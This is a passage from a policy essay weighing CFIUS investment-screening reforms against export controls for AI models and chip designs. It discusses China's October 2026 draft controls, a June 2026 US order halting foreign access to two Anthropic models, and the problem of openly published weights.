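Heifetz and Grotto address a different problem, arguing that CFIUS spends time on harmless deals and makes investment from allied countries more expensive for American start-ups. Spending less time on harmless deals would give its officials more time for dangerous ones. Their nine recommendations are compatible with a narrow expansion of CFIUS's powers and could free some of the staff that an expansion would need.

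One of the simplest changes would exempt common encryption software from mandatory filing. Under US export rules, a product can count as an encryption item even if another company, such as Amazon Web Services, supplies all the encryption. Nearly any business with its own software may therefore have to check whether it must file. Encryption is one of the few features of the 40-person firm's model business that might trigger a mandatory filing, although it has little to do with why a foreign buyer would want the model. CFIUS could still review a takeover after the change.

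They also want CFIUS to publish anonymised explanations of when it has jurisdiction. These would be especially useful for unclear AI cases, such as a licence combined with hiring most of a start-up's staff. Without naming the companies, the committee could explain how many hires and which rights made the deal an acquisition. In a February 2026 request for comments (Federal Register, 2026), Treasury said it was considering whether to tell the public more about the risks of certain deals.

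Speed matters most to companies that are short of money. Investors used to buy a small passive stake immediately and receive further rights, such as a board seat, once CFIUS had cleared them. Since May 2023, CFIUS guidance has required companies to submit any mandatory filing 30 days before such an investor receives any shares. Heifetz and Grotto want to restore the earlier practice. This seems reasonable if the investor gets no technical information while it waits, though CFIUS would struggle to check informal conversations with the engineers.

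Many investors reportedly now keep their stakes below 10 percent to stay clear of a CFIUS threshold. Suppose a 40-person firm wants to raise $50 million by selling 20 percent of its shares, and a British fund is willing to buy them all. If the fund stays below 10 percent, it can invest less than $25 million. The firm then has to find the rest elsewhere, and the delay could be serious if it is about to pay for its first production run of chips.

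This evidence comes from consultations with dozens of lawyers and a workshop in June 2025. Heifetz and Grotto do not estimate the costs in dollars or compare funding for screened start-ups with funding for similar unscreened companies. Such a comparison would need to separate the effect of screening from the effects of changes in interest rates and trade policy. The lawyers' clients would benefit from lighter rules, which is a reason for some caution, but several of the proposals would reduce the lawyers' own fees, which makes those proposals more credible.

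Official figures support part of the complaint. Treasury says CFIUS approved more than 90 percent of the deals it reviewed over the past five years, about 70 percent of them in the first phase. CSIS reports that parties refiled about a quarter of the distinct transactions in 2024, often to gain time, and that some lawyers tell clients to allow five to six months from filing to completion. Although CFIUS approves most deals, a start-up may still lose an investor that does not want to wait.

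Treasury's proposed Known Investor Program would collect information from frequent investors in advance. To qualify, a foreign investor would need to have filed at least three deals in the past three years and expect another within 12 months. The program might help a large Japanese company or an Emirati state fund, but a small venture fund from an allied country that wanted to invest in the 40-person firm probably would not qualify. CSIS points out that CFIUS would still have to assess each American target, so even a known investor might not get a faster answer about a chip designer.

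Some of the savings would weaken protection. Heifetz and Grotto propose ending mitigation agreements after five years unless senior officials renew them. Five years would often be long enough to protect a finished model, which may be out of date much sooner. The limit would work less well for an investor that keeps its board seat, because the company's engineers will have designed newer chips by then. Officials could reasonably let restrictions on an old model expire while renewing those on access to current work.

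### What export controls do better

Export controls apply to transfers of technology, so the 40-person firm needs the same licence to send its accelerator designs to Shanghai whether the recipient is a shareholder, a customer, its own subsidiary or a remote engineer.

The rules also cover electronic transfers of non-public technical data, as Tech Policy Press' *Did the US Government Just Set an AI Export Precedent* notes. Officials can therefore control a transfer when it happens, while a forced sale may come years after the investor first had access to the data.

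Export controls have to describe a technology clearly enough for an exporter to recognise it. This is simpler for chips, whose processing performance is fairly easy to calculate, than for training methods. An engineer may not know whether a control on "advanced training methods" covers a technique for keeping a large training run stable. She may be able to explain the technique in one sentence on a call, and officials may never learn that she did. When a company does apply for a licence, the agency needs staff who can judge the application before the project moves on.

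### China's draft of October 2026

China is trying to write such definitions. On 16 October 2026 its commerce and science ministries proposed adding 40 technologies to the country's export control catalogue, 23 of them in AI. Stan (2026), in *China proposes export controls on its advanced AI models and chip designs*, reports that the draft would cover:

- the weights, source code and other core parts of models with at least 2 trillion parameters, or that rank in the world's top ten on tests such as performance and safety;
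- methods of designing AI chips that need a 14-nanometre or finer manufacturing process, or that stack several chips together;
- some memory chip designs.

If the 40-person firm were Chinese, its model would fail the size test, with only 1.5 percent of the required parameters. DeepSeek-V3 has about a third of the required parameters, but might have qualified through its ranking when it was new. The firm's accelerator designs would almost certainly be covered, because a chip that fast would be hard to make with an older process.

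Unlike a fixed threshold, the ranking test adjusts as models improve, but a developer may not know before training whether its model will qualify. A model could also drop out of the top ten because a competitor released a better one, even though its own weights had not changed.

According to Global Times' *China adds 40 technologies in AI, biomedicine and PV for export controls* (2026), China's draft export controls would ban exports of 14 technologies and restrict the other 26. The banned technologies include the core technology of large models trained on important sensitive national data, and of AI agents that serve defence or critical information infrastructure. Companies could presumably still export most of the AI technologies they sell, some with a licence.

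The draft would still let foreign customers use Chinese models through a website, an app or a programming interface. Running a covered model on servers abroad would count as an export, although Chinese companies using their own overseas cloud servers could get an automatic licence. Chinese developers could therefore sell services abroad while officials monitored transfers of the underlying technology. But controls on transferring weights would not stop customers from using a model's answers to train a cheaper imitation, a method known as distillation.

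According to AsiaOne's *Beijing seeks tighter grip on AI exports amid US rivalry* (2026), the controls would not cover technology that is already public and would simplify licensing for exports of open-source technology. A large model could therefore need official clearance only until its developer publishes its weights.

The registration system already gives officials a chance to check models before release. Since 16 October, exporters have had to register certain technology transfers, and this requirement will apply until final rules replace the draft. On 22 October, an account affiliated with the state broadcaster CCTV said that DeepSeek and another developer, MiniMax, had registered to release models openly and license them overseas (ChinaTechNews, *China won’t stop its AI from going global*, 2026). The immediate effect on these companies was an additional step rather than a ban.

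The proposed rules name AI agents, so they might have given Chinese officials a clearer reason to intervene before Manus moved to Singapore. Officials would have had to show that Manus's technology met the relevant definition and that the company had exported it. They could not have used the rules alone to control its engineers' experience.

### The American order against two Anthropic models

The US Commerce Department applied export controls to the use of AI models in June 2026, when it ordered the American developer Anthropic to get approval before foreign nationals used its new models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5 (Bloomberg Government's *Lutnick’s Anthropic Crackdown Claims New Power Over AI Models* (2026)). Anthropic could not verify its users' nationality at scale, so the 12 June order led to a worldwide shutdown of both models (Small Wars Journal's *America’s AI Kill Switch Has No Rules*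 (2026)). Lawfare, a legal publication, describes this as the first enforcement of export controls against access to an AI model.

About two weeks later, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick let a list of trusted partners use Mythos 5 again. His letter also removed the licence requirement for foreign employees of those partners and of Anthropic, according to Tech Policy Press' *Commerce Eased Its Block on Anthropic’s Mythos But Major Questions Remain*. By 6 July the department had revoked the order altogether, according to a Shenzhen trade office's bulletin (深圳市商务发展促进中心, *贸易相关措施与法律服务周报*, 2026).

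Supporters of such a power can argue that it works quickly. The order reportedly followed a jailbreak, a way around a model's safeguards. CFIUS could not have responded because there was no foreign investment to review, and a new export regulation would have taken much longer than a letter. If officials believed that foreign users could do serious damage within days, they had few other ways to stop access in time.

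The legal basis was much less clear. Export law applies when someone sends or releases technology, but a customer who uses a model online does not receive its weights. The Harvard Law Review calls the deemed export theory a strained fit. A model's future answers do not exist yet, and the Commerce Department has said that potential access to technology does not count as releasing it. Officials also could not easily rely on the control list, because the department had abandoned its 2025 entry for model weights.

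The action immediately harmed Anthropic and its customers, including American customers who lost access to the models. A technology industry source told Axios that foreign buyers would be less willing to commit to American AI if they thought Washington could switch it off (Axios' *Trump's AI export strategy runs into Trump's export controls* (2026)). The Center for American Progress, a left-leaning think tank, argues that the action effectively turned a voluntary government framework for powerful models into licensing. Just Security notes that it was unclear why officials had singled out Anthropic.

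China's draft and the American order have almost opposite targets. China would control transfers of the technology behind its most advanced models but not online access to them. Washington restricted online access but left its control on exporting model weights unenforced. Neither approach covers everything a competitor might want, since access to a model does not provide its training code, and a ban on exporting weights does not stop a competitor from using the model's answers to imitate it.

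A nationality rule would be easier for the 40-person firm to apply to its employees than to a million users of its model, whose passports it could not easily check. The firm could check 40 personnel files in an afternoon, and it already has to consider deemed exports when it shares some technologies with foreign staff. Officials who want to protect chip designs and training code should therefore focus on the few people who can open them, much as the Justice Department's data rule focuses on access to sensitive databases.

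### Weights that anyone can download

A developer that publishes its model weights transfers them without selling shares, opening a foreign subsidiary, hiring anyone or negotiating a licence with each user. A competitor in Shanghai can download the weights without identifying itself. CFIUS has no transaction to review, and an ownership register would not show who downloaded them. The withdrawn American export control also excluded published weights.

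If the 40-person firm has published its model, blocking a Chinese company from licensing the same weights would achieve almost nothing. Blocking the purchase of the whole firm could still protect its accelerator designs, unpublished training code and plans for the next model. A reviewer should therefore ask what the buyer would get that it can't already download.

A government could instead require approval before a developer first publishes an advanced model. This would be a much larger power than investment screening, and it would burden researchers and small companies that build on free models, as well as the developer. It would also work poorly if only one country adopted it, because users could download a competing model from another. Limiting the requirement to models with unusual dangers confirmed by thorough testing would reduce the burden, but officials would have to identify those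 dangers before publication because they could not recall the copies afterwards.

An investor might want more from a firm than its published weights. A competitor can run and adapt the 40-person firm's model the day it downloads the weights, but to train a better model, it may still need the firm's unpublished training code and the engineers who wrote it.
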